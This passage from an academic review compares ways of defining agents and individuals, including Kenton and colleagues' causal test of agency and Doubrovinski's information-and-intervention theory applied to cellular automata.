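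Kenton and colleagues define an agent causally, as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. Suppose someone rewires a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat would still turn the heater on when the room is cold, so it is not an agent by itself. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Similarly, for most AI systems trained by reward, the training process is an agent but the finished, unchanging policy generally is not. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

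They turn this idea into an experimental procedure, which they illustrate with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but on a quarter of trials it slips on ice and goes the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right gets it 70% of the time and choosing left only 30%. If the experimenter instead puts the cheese mostly on the left, the mouse will switch sides once it has had enough trials to learn this, which identifies its choice as a decision.

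If a further intervention makes getting cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer adapts to changes in the ice. This shows that the mouse's goal is cheese and that its position mattered only as a way to get it.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally and can learn about each intervention. The procedure also mistakes two agents with a shared goal for one. More importantly for boundaries, it labels variables that the modeler has chosen. If the model leaves out the cheese, the procedure will label the mouse's position as its goal. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the level of detail in the model may determine whether the procedure finds an agent at all.

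| Criterion | What it rules out | Does it need a steady state? | Is a thermostat an agent or individual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch | systems with large leaks or a boundary that does not last | no | it can have a boundary, but does little to maintain itself |
| Rosas and colleagues | nothing, though some divisions fit badly | no | it has a causal blanket, like everything else |
| Krakauer and colleagues | nothing outright, since individuality is a matter of degree | no, but estimates from a single record usually assume stable statistics | to a small degree |
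| Kenton and colleagues | anything that would not adapt to new effects of its actions | no, but behaviour must settle after each intervention | only together with its design process |

The difference between the criteria is clearer for a cell. A bacterium that swims towards sugar and repairs its membrane fits Critch's definition of a living system well. But if sugar became poisonous, a bacterium with a fixed response would keep swimming towards it, and only later generations might evolve to avoid it. By Kenton and colleagues' reasoning about thermostats, the agent would then be the bacterium together with the evolutionary process that shaped it.

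### Combining information with intervention

Doubrovinski (2026) argues in *Individuality from information and intervention* that defining individuals requires both measures of information and interventions. Two exact copies of an object have the same contents, so no measure of their contents can tell them apart, but disturbing one copy need not affect the other. Interventions alone are not enough either. Doubrovinski proves that two systems can share a history and a record of which interventions make a difference, yet contain different individuals.

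The theory applies to cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by a fixed rule. To follow an object through time, one disturbs a region and looks for a later region from which the disturbance could be inferred. The object can therefore move or gradually replace all its material, so a moving beetle can be tracked without being labelled in advance. Doubrovinski notes that Krakauer and colleagues use fixed sets of variables, which cannot represent such turnover.

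The theory's counterpart to a Markov blanket is "autonomy". A region is autonomous if some later region preserves almost all the information about disturbances to it, but very little about disturbances to the ring of cells around it. Doubrovinski tested this on a rule that sets a cell to 1 if an odd number of its four neighbours were 1, and to 0 otherwise. The rule repeatedly copies any pattern to four new places. For a 4 × 4 pattern, the copy contained no information about disturbances to a ring one cell wide after 8, 16, 24 or 32 steps, but 12 bits after 9 or 15 steps. These figures are the same for every 4 × 4 pattern, so autonomy doesn't single out any of them as an individual.

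For autonomy to pick out particular regions, the rule has to allow membranes, and Doubrovinski explains why two simple designs fail. If the membrane consists of ordinary cell states, a random disturbance will almost certainly break it. If it is a permanent wall built into the rule, it encloses a region, but one can already find that region from a map of which cells influence which, without measuring any information. The membrane must instead be able to break and then repair itself. Nave found this ability missing from fixed blankets, and Critch tried to include it by requiring a living system to maintain its own boundary. Nobody has yet constructed a rule in which autonomy provably selects only the regions inside such membranes.
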